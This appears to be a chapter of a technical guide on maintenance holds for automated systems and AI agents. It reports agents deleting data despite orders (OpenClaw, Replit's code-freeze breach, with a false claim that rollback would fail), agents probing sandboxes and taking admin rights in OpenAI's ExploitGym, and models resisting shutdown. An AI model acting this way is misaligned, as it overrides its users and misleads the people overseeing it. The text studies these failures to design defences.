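Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. If that inbox never filled the agent's context window, she learned little about how the agent would behave on her real inbox. Similarly, OpenAI's staging cluster was too small to reveal the fault that caused its December 2024 outage.

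It isn't clear why the messages from the phone had no effect. According to a reply to Yue reported by PC Gamer (2026), the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, though she might have had to repeat it for each queued task. Yue wrote "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but never sent the word alone. If the reply is right, OpenClaw had a working stop command that a frightened user could easily miss.

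Reports of the damage differ. TechBriefly's headline (2026) reports 200 lost emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. They all rely on Yue's own account, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that none of it happened. However, researchers have since reproduced the kind of failure she described.

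### How compaction loses an order to wait

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on Yue's case. They told an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox and not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a message asked it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

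The summary kept the order in 25 of the 100 sessions, and deletions followed in two of those (8%). Deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the summary had dropped the order. Losing the order therefore accounts for most of the deletions.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of trials. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models often respect anyway, such as not destroying production data. A maintenance hold is like the organisation-specific rules. Writing to a table is normally harmless, so an agent that no longer has the instruction in its context has no other reason to refrain.

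The model that wrote the summary affected the result more than the model that acted on it. Agents running on three different models broke the rules in 7% to 13% of trials when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude models wrote them. A team should therefore repeat its tests when it changes the model that writes its summaries, even if the agent stays the same.

In longer coding tasks, the loss builds up. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can recover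 much of its task by rereading its files, but the rules often exist only in the conversation.

### Replit's code freeze

Agents can also disobey an order that people keep repeating. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a company that runs events for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change the code. By SaaStr's count, he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and deleted data from the company's live database.

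According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. If so, it acted much like a recovery loop that treats an unexpected reading as a fault to correct. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. People repairing an agent's damage should check for themselves what they can restore.

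Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Later sources support the first and third of these:

- Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation went into beta testing. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published application. Replit creates it automatically if the development database contains data, but users with an older type of database have to switch on an option when they publish.
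- Replit also released Plan Mode, in which users can discuss work with the agent without starting any changes to the code, according to the announcement reproduced by PulseAugur.

The separate database is the stronger protection because an agent that can reach only development data can't delete live data. But separating the databases doesn't enforce a code freeze. Plan Mode can enforce one if Replit's software withholds the editing tools while the mode is on. If the mode only adds an instruction to the model's context, it could fail the same way Lemkin's warnings did.

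### What a persistent agent does when something is blocked

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that persistence is valuable for complex tasks but can amplify misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended). In the ExploitGym evaluation, its agents rarely gave up on a task, and as they kept working, they often turned to methods that were not allowed.

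Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to probe the limits of their test environment and to join the board.

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Models learned to probe their surroundings, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a certain time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this, which can reinforce the behaviour. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one training run.

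Maintenance creates similar conditions. When an engineer withdraws a database tool, the agent can't finish its task, and a tool it expects to use doesn't work. A persistent agent may then look for another way to write to the table.

The danger is probably smaller in ordinary products than in that evaluation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that developers give a model) from Codex, its coding product. With this setup, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI was testing its own models. It also changed the harness and system prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the system prompt alone.

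### Interruptions that do not teach avoidance

Interruptions during training can also affect what an agent learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In *Interruptibility* (2017), Yudkowsky describes this as part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes.

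Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to bring in the boxes.

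The first part of their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The agent follows different rules, such as "stand still", until the interruption ends. Whether it still learns a bias from interruptions depends on its learning algorithm.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. After each step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

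Q-learning: target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Orseau and Armstrong construct a case with γ = 0.5 in which the agent chooses between two routes. On the first, nobody interrupts it and it earns 0.9 at every step. On the second, it earns 1 at every step except when people force it to take an action that earns nothing. A constant reward of r per step is worth r ÷ (1 − γ) in total, so the first route is worth 1.8 and the second would be worth 2 without interruptions. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75.

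Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually takes, even a forced one, so it learns to prefer the route with fewer interruptions. Q-learning uses the best next action even if a person forced the agent to take a different one, so it still values the second route at 2 and does not learn to avoid it. A small change also keeps Sarsa from learning to avoid interruptions. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's normal behaviour instead of the forced one.

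The proof requires a learning agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions could prevent. The agent must therefore sometimes ignore the stop button, although less and less often as it learns. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets a press fail with probability c ÷ log(t), where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about one press in 14 would still fail after a million steps. A stop button built to this schedule would be unacceptable for anyone working inside a machine, but *Safely Interruptible Agents* concerns what the agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents and also requires exploration.

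This condition matters less for most deployed language-model agents, because their weights usually stay fixed while they work. A person can stop such an agent every time without changing what it has learned, but records of past interruptions may remain in its context or stored notes.

The theory offers less help during training. Developers often train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can be made safe to interrupt. They also warn that simply deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. Safe interruptibility would not have helped Yue either, because her agent had lost her instruction, which can happen even if an agent has not learned to avoid interruptions.

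### Enforcing the mode in the harness

In tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A maintenance mode for an agent should therefore work even if the model doesn't cooperate. The harness is a good place to enforce this mode, because the model produces output only when the harness calls it, and the model's tool calls have no effect until the harness carries them out.

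In the example of the data-cleaning agent, the harness would check the list of holds before every model call and every tool call. While Ana's hold covers the agent, the harness makes neither. The mode also has to cover other ways for the work to continue:

| What could continue the work | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The agent's current run | The harness makes no more model calls and lets the current tool call finish or kills it |
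| A subagent, which another agent started to do part of its work | The harness stops every run that the held agent started, directly or through other subagents |
| A timed wake-up or a new message | The harness stores it and starts nothing |
| A restart of the harness | The harness reads the holds before it resumes any run |
| A script that the agent has already started | An engineer or the harness kills the process on its machine |
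| Another tool, or a copy of the agent elsewhere | The database refuses every account the agent can use |

As with containers, the harness should block new subagents before stopping the existing ones. It also can't rely on the parent agent to pass on an order, because a subagent has its own context and may never receive it.

Revoking the agent's access at the database still protects the table if the harness has a fault or the agent finds a way around it. Some of the agent's credentials may also give access to other systems, so the engineer should revoke only its permission to write to the table, where the database allows this.

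The stop command needs the same independence from the model. The harness should check each user message before the model receives it, and pause the agent if the word "stop" appears anywhere in the message. This will cause some false alarms, for example when a user asks about a bus stop, but a pause is easy to undo. Yue's last two messages would have triggered a pause. A large button on the phone would be better still, provided it sends the command straight to the harness.

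Sometimes an agent has to keep working during a repair. The data-cleaning agent might have other tables to process while Ana corrects one. The harness can then leave it running without write access to the held table, and end the run after, say, three refused attempts to write to it. The limit keeps a persistent agent from spending hours looking for another way to change the table.

A team can test most of this in an afternoon. The team should give a test agent enough text to trigger several compactions, set a hold, and ask for something the hold forbids. It should also send a stop message while a long tool call is running, because a harness that reads messages only between steps will still pass if the agent is idle when the message arrives.

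### Whether telling the agent helps

An agent that keeps running should receive a notice, because otherwise it can't distinguish a deliberate block from a fault. For the held table, the notice might read:

"Ana is correcting the dates table by hand. Your write access to it is off on purpose, and nothing is broken. Do not retry the write or look for another way to make it. Work on other tables or end your run. The harness will send you a message when maintenance is over."

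Such a notice has to be accurate. If it gave a database failure as the reason, to keep things simple, the agent might try to repair the database. The notice's last sentence is there to keep the agent from treating a missing notice as permission, since a summary may omit the notice.

The rule's position in the context also matters. Chen put the same rule in different places and then compacted the context. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but did not rise when it was in a system message that the harness preserved. Chen also had the harness reinsert rules after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens (short pieces of text) and brought violations back to zero.

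If users state constraints in conversation, the harness first has to find them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of constraints, which they added to the summary. The list retained more than 90% of the constraints, whereas ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. A maintenance mode doesn't need this extra model, because the harness already has the list of holds and can write the notice from it.

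The evidence that a notice changes behaviour is encouraging but mixed. In the inbox experiment, repeating the order after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. Chen's reinserted rules did better, with no violations. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Wang and colleagues ran the inbox experiment on only one. The summaries may also have contributed. In one session they describe, the summary had turned the task into deleting promotional emails and spam, so a repeated order would have conflicted with it.

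Chen's larger test found no violations, but that result is statistically compatible with a violation rate of up to 1.4%. At that rate, an agent that had 200 opportunities to write to the held table during a repair would do so about three times. A notice is worth including because it is easy to add and probably prevents many attempts, but the database should still refuse the writes.

Whether to announce maintenance in advance is harder to judge. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that people interrupt at 2 a.m. every night. Ideally, it would prepare its work for the interruption without resisting it, but they leave this problem open and suggest it might need a completely different solution. Early notice could let the data-cleaning agent finish its current group of rows, but it also gives a badly behaved agent time to prepare to resist. The engineer can get most of the benefit with less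 risk by first withdrawing the tools for irreversible actions, then having the harness stop the run at its next safe point.

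## Returning the system to automatic operation

When Ana has corrected the last date, the table is right, but the rest of the system is not yet ready for automatic recovery. Jobs have been piling up since the previous afternoon, several loops are off, and some settings are there only for the repair. If she lifts every hold at once, all the loops will act within minutes on whatever state the system is in.

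### The order of return

1. Account for the people. Whoever leads the repair asks each person with a hold whether they have finished, because a hold that someone released by mistake looks the same as one released on completion.
2. Account for the changes. Repairs leave temporary measures behind, such as a network rule that blocks the agents, a longer deadline or a muted alarm. Someone has to decide which to keep and reverse the rest.
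3. Compare the actual state with the recorded one. Argo CD will undo any manual change that is missing from the recorded settings. The nightly restore job will put back the incorrect rows that Ana deleted unless she makes a new backup first.
4. Decide what to do with the backlog while nothing can start working on it.
5. Restore one loop at a time and watch it for longer than its longest interval before restoring the next.
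6. Remove the last lock, the hold that belongs to the repair itself.

A loop that can switch others on should return after them, or it may restore them too early. For the data-cleaning agent, this gives roughly the following order:

| Loops to restore | What to do first | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Model, harness and database client library | Give one copy of the harness write access and start a short test run | 500 rows, which a person compares with the raw files |
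| Temporal | Look for deadlines that passed during the pause | More than 100 seconds of retries |
| Slurm and machine auto-repair | Delete jobs that nobody needs any more | One complete cleaning job |
| Kubernetes and the autoscaler | Cap the number of copies | More than 300 seconds after a deliberate crash |
| Argo CD | Bring the recorded settings up to date | Several times its usual delay |
| Timed jobs | Make the new backup | The first run at 2 a.m. |
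| Repair agent | Tell its team what has changed | The first failed import it handles |

Each step releases more loops from the repair's own hold, and in this case part of that hold stays on for another night. Dependencies also affect when automation can resume. In October 2025, for example, AWS re-enabled automatic failover only after the service that starts new machines had recovered.

Many copies of the same program can also overload a system if they all restart together. On June 12, 2025, a policy change brought down Service Control, the software that checks requests to Google Cloud, according to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025). A later part of the report, reproduced on the software company Ventrata's status page, says that in some large regions the restarting programs overloaded a database table they all used, because they lacked suitable randomized backoff. Recovery in one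 of these regions took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. Google's engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

### How long the backlog lasts

Suppose jobs arrive at 100 a minute and a team suspends processing for two hours:

backlog = 120 minutes × 100 jobs a minute = 12,000 jobs

New jobs keep arriving after the return, so only the capacity left over can reduce the backlog:

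time to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

| Capacity, jobs a minute | Left over for the backlog | Time to clear 12,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Never |
| 120 | 20 | 10 hours |
| 150 | 50 | 4 hours |
| 200 | 100 | 2 hours |

The last row matches a rule in *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library: to recover from an hour's outage, a system needs double its capacity for another hour. With capacity for 120 jobs a minute, each hour of suspension takes five hours to make up, so a team should work out the recovery time before it agrees to a long repair. Renting more machines shortens the wait, but the Amazon Builders' Library warns that other systems may not be ready for the extra load. A database that has just been repaired is a likely example.

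The order of processing affects which jobs wait, but not how long the backlog takes to clear. If the system takes the oldest jobs first at 120 a minute, a job that arrives at the moment of return waits 100 minutes, and later jobs are also delayed until the backlog is gone. If it takes the newest first, new jobs run almost at once and the old ones use whatever capacity is left. Amazon's customers prefer to have their fresh data processed first, so some of its systems check each message's age and move old ones to a separate queue, which they work through after catching up with the live one.

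Newest-first processing is risky when two jobs change the same record. The newer job runs at once, and hours later the older one overwrites its change. A version check at every write, like the one for fencing tokens, prevents this.

### Replaying, merging or discarding missed work

A team can often avoid processing the whole backlog. For scheduled work, the documentation of Cadence, a workflow engine similar to Temporal, suggests asking whether each period matters independently. It does when a job processes only the previous hour's events, so if an outage stops three runs, someone has to run all three later.

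| Choice | When it fits | Main risk | Time to clear in the example, at 120 jobs a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay every job | Each job covers its own period or customer | Long delays, and duplicates if some jobs had already run | 10 hours |
| Merge jobs | Only the latest state matters | Losing a step that had an effect of its own | 1 hour, if the jobs concern 1,200 records and only the newest job for each record runs |
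| Discard jobs | The result no longer has any use, or a full synchronisation will cover it | Deleting work that somebody still needs | None |

The agent's missed 2 a.m. run can be merged into one morning run that cleans all the raw files that have arrived. Invoices need replaying, with a check for those that already went out. A warning that a delivery will be late is worthless once the delivery has arrived, so it can be discarded. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* lists leaving such messages in the queue as a common mistake. Some Amazon systems drop any message older than their latest full synchronisation. Where no synchronisation exists, the team should keep a copy of the discarded jobs for a few weeks in case someone asks for one.

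Scheduling software often makes this choice by default. Temporal's *Schedule* lists settings for a run that falls due while an earlier one is still open or paused. The default, Skip, discards the new run. BufferOne keeps one run for later, which is close to merging, and BufferAll keeps all new runs and runs them in sequence. Under its default catch-up window, Temporal may start a delayed run up to a year late.

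Temporal recommends unpausing the workflow first and then its schedule. An operator can then use the Backfill command to carry out the runs that Temporal skipped. Temporal's guide to missed actions recommends comparing recent runs with the schedule to find out how many were skipped.

Kubernetes, by contrast, counts the runs that fall due while a scheduled job is suspended as missed and schedules them immediately when the suspension ends, unless the job has a starting deadline. One engineer on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker, read the passage describing this behavior and still found it unclear what would happen when a suspension ended. According to Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a CronJob Can't Be Restarted*, the controller won't start a job that has missed more than 100 runs and logs an error instead. After a two-hour suspension, an hourly job would therefore start at once, but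 a job that runs every minute would have missed 120 runs and would not start.

The engineer can avoid both surprises by giving the job a starting deadline before suspending it. With a deadline of ten minutes, Kubernetes will not start the 2 a.m. run when Ana lifts the suspension at 10 a.m. An administrator has to disable the scheduler beforehand to avoid GitLab's burst of test runs.

### Controllers that keep summing while disconnected

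Process engineers met a related problem long before anyone had software queues. In a factory or power station, a controller compares a measurement with its target and adjusts a valve or motor. If it reacts only to the present error, a small error usually remains, so most controllers also react to the sum of past errors. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give an equation that, without a third term for the error's rate of change, reads:

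u(t) = kp × e(t) + ki × ∫ e(τ) dτ

Here *u* is the controller's output, *e* is the error (target minus measurement), and the integral adds up the error from the start until now. The constant kp sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, and ki sets how strongly it reacts to the accumulated error.

The sum causes trouble when the controller is connected to the sensor but not to the valve. Suppose a controller keeps water at 70°C, and the temperature holds steady with the valve 40% open. Let kp be 2 percentage points per degree and ki 0.1 points per degree per minute. A technician shuts the valve by hand for an hour, and the water stays at 60°C throughout.

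| Moment | Error | Proportional term | Integral term | Computed valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0° | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| After an hour with the valve shut | 10° | 20% | 100% | 120% |
| When the water is back at 70°C | 0° | 0% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

When the technician reconnects the valve, it opens fully. It is still fully open when the water reaches 70°C, although 40% would be enough. The integral term falls only while the water is above 70°C. Removing the 60 extra percentage points takes 600 degree-minutes of overshoot, for example an hour at 80°C.

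Engineers call this integral windup. It also happens outside repairs, whenever a valve or motor reaches its limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that full throttle can barely hold the speed. The throttle stays fully open even after the car regains its set speed, so the car overshoots. According to IEEE, the effect grows with the time spent at the limit and with the integral gain ki.

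The simplest remedy, conditional integration, stops the sum while the output is at its limit. Back-calculation adjusts the sum instead. It compares the computed output with what the valve is actually doing and feeds the difference back:

change in the integral term per minute = ki × e + kaw × (actual output − computed output)

The same feedback can also run during manual control, so that the computed output follows the opening the technician sets. With kaw at 2 per minute in the water example, the computed opening settles at 0.5%, where the two parts of the equation cancel. When automatic control resumes, the valve starts from 0.5% and at first opens by about one percentage point a minute. Engineers use the term "bumpless transfer" for a switch to automatic without a jump. If the technician warms the water to 70°C by hand before switching back, the error is zero, and the computed and actual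 openings match exactly.

Industrial controllers often have bumpless transfer built in. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes controllers whose output starts from the value in force during manual operation when they return to automatic. One setting turns this off for loops without an integral term, so the technician should check the loop before relying on the feature.

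### Stale readings and expired timers in software

The length of a queue is also a running total of the jobs that arrived minus the jobs the system finished. If an autoscaler starts one machine for every 100 waiting jobs, it will start 120 machines after the two-hour suspension, regardless of how many the normal load requires. The same remedies apply fairly directly. The team can cap the number of machines, just as a valve has a limit, or move the old jobs to a separate queue that the autoscaler does not count.

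Old health data can do more damage, because the first control loop that reads the records may treat machines that did not report during a repair as dead, as Reddit's autoscaler did with the moved servers. Health checks should therefore resume and complete at least one full round before anything that acts on their results resumes. A status page can also show finished work as still running, as GitLab does with test jobs during maintenance mode. GitLab advises users to restart these test runs once the mode is off.

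When someone lifts the pause on a Temporal workflow, expired timers and stored messages take effect together. A timer that cancels an unpaid order might cancel it even though the customer paid during the repair, if the workflow handles the timer before the payment message. Before lifting the pause, the engineer should list the expired timers and read the workflow's code to see what each one triggers.

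Protection against duplicates can expire too. One type of Amazon SQS queue detects a repeated message for five minutes. After that, it treats the repeat as new, according to AWS's *Outage recovery scenarios in Amazon SQS*. After a two-hour suspension, the sender therefore has to check whether the original message arrived before resending it.

### MISO's forgotten trigger

Some returns to automatic operation fail because nobody switches the automation back on. This happened on August 14, 2003, at MISO, which oversaw power grid reliability in much of the American Midwest. That afternoon, the largest blackout in North American history up to then affected about 50 million people, according to Layton's edited version of an industry report.

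MISO used a state estimator, software that combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. A second program used this picture to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* sets out what happened to the two programs:

| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's result contains too large an error, because its model shows a disconnected line as working |
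| 13:00 | An analyst, who has turned off the trigger that runs the estimator every five minutes, corrects the line and gets a good result |
| 13:07 | The second program also works. The analyst forgets the trigger and goes to lunch |
| 14:02 | Another line, in southern Ohio, fails |
| About 14:40 | Staff discover that the trigger is off and turn it on, but the estimator fails again |
| 15:09 | An operator wrongly tells the engineer that the Ohio line is working |
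| About 15:29 | The operator calls the neighbouring grid operator, PJM, to check the line's status |
| 15:41 | Both programs have worked again, with the second run by hand |
| 16:04 | Both run automatically |
| About 16:06 | The cascade of failures begins |

The analyst tested the repair only by running the programs by hand. This showed that they could produce a correct result, but not that they would run again without help. Waiting five minutes for the next automatic run would have tested that too. After returning a system to automatic operation, the engineer checks that it starts by itself, whereas the check after locking it is that nothing does.

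The trigger was off for at least another 93 minutes, long enough for 18 automatic runs. With the trigger on, a run would have failed by 14:07, five minutes after the Ohio line failed. If the rest of the work had taken as long as it did, both programs would have been working again at about 15:31, about 35 minutes before the cascade. By 15:31, FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio, had already lost a line, at 15:05, and its grid could no longer withstand certain further failures.

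Nobody can say whether a warning would have prevented the blackout. MISO still regarded the programs as under development. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed shortly after 14:14, and nobody in its control room realised this for more than an hour. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. A similar alarm for missing results at MISO, set to sound after two missed runs, would have alerted the analyst within about ten minutes.

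The operator's wrong answer at 15:09 caused another 20-minute delay. Anyone comparing a system's actual state with its recorded state should get each fact from the equipment or its owner, even if a colleague seems sure.

### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

An automatic response can also resume and still have no effect. Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators began to stop. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor. Three emergency pumps started automatically, and an operator saw that they were running. But a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry in less than two minutes.

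Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator checked the valves and opened them.

These valves were supposed to be closed only during a specific test of the emergency pumps, and staff had closed them for that test two days earlier. Investigators could not confirm the obvious explanation, that nobody reopened them. The operators might instead have closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident, or someone might have closed them after the test from a control point outside the control room.

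Investigators concluded that the eight minutes without emergency water did not significantly affect the outcome, although discovering the closed valves added to the operators' confusion. A relief valve that stuck open for 2 hours 22 minutes did far more harm, because it let cooling water escape from the reactor while the operators believed the reactor had too much.

Both faults show how a panel can mislead people about the state of a plant. The emergency pumps were running, but no water flowed. The relief valve's light had gone out because the power that opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

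The data-cleaning agent could return in a similar condition. If Ana forgets to restore its write permission, Kubernetes, Temporal and the harness will all show as running, but no rows will change. She should check the table for newly cleaned rows. To test the recovery functions, she can crash a harmless program and see whether Kubernetes restarts it. The yellow tag's software counterparts, such as alarm mutes and maintenance banners, should also be removed as soon as the work is over.

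### Return by a timer or by a person

A timer would have helped MISO. If the trigger had switched itself back on after an hour, the estimator would have resumed while the analyst was away. An early run would have done no harm, because the estimator only calculates. A timer can usually restart monitoring, measurements and alarms in the same way. For a function that changes the system, a timer carries the same risk as a lock that expires too early.

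Suppose a team does 200 repairs a year and forgets to restore automation after one in 50. Four systems a year would then have no recovery until somebody notices. A timer that restores automation would prevent those four cases. But if one repair in ten takes longer than planned, and the engineer forgets to extend the timer in one of every ten such cases, the timer will end two suspensions a year too early. The two early returns could still do more harm than the four forgotten systems, because an early return could destroy a month of checkpoints, while a forgotten system may lose only some idle hours.

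Calling the lock's holder at the planned end time, while keeping the lock in place, avoids both kinds of mistake if somebody answers. If the holder doesn't answer within a fixed time, the alarm should go to whoever is on call. Temporal's workflow pause lasts until someone lifts it and sends no reminder, so users have to arrange these alerts themselves.

A team can also let software restore a function once set conditions are met. For the agent's table, the conditions might be that no one still has a hold in place, every date passes the check and a new backup exists. This is safer than a timer alone, but software can check only what it can measure. It can't detect whether a technician still has a hand inside a machine, so a person who can see the machine must release it.

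### Telling an agent what changed

When an agent resumes, its context still contains the table as it was before the repair, along with unfinished plans based on that version. If the harness makes the next model call without updating the context, the agent may continue correcting dates that Ana has already corrected.

Starting a new run with a short briefing is usually safer than resuming the old one, because the new context contains no outdated readings. The agent does lose its earlier reasoning, which matters little for cleaning rows but more for a long investigation. If the old run has to continue, the agent must read the briefing before anything else. Otherwise, it might first read a request that Temporal stored during the pause, such as one from the previous evening to "fix the dates table". The harness should also mark each waiting message with its arrival time.

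For the data-cleaning agent, the briefing might read:

"You were stopped yesterday at 15:10, and it is now 10:05. Ana has corrected the day and month in the dates table by hand. Everything you read from that table before the stop is out of date, so read a row again before changing it. Your last write, to rows 4,001 to 4,500, did not take effect. The 02:00 run did not happen, and this run replaces it. Do not swap days and months in any row. You may now write to the table."

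Some of this information can come from records, such as Temporal's history of the pause. The list of changed rows should come from the database, because Ana may not remember every edit after a night's work. Only she can explain why she made the changes, and without that explanation the agent might mistake her corrections for new errors.

The harness should keep the briefing in a part of the context that compaction does not alter. However, the evidence that agents follow repeated instructions comes from tests of prohibitions, and ceasing to rely on old readings is a different task. A team should test this separately, for example by changing a few rows of a test table during a pause and checking whether the agent overwrites them.

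If the briefing fails, a version check can again protect the table. Each write must include the version of the row that the agent last read, so the database rejects the write if the row has changed since then. The rejection should include the reason and the current row, so that the agent rereads the row instead of looking for another way to write.
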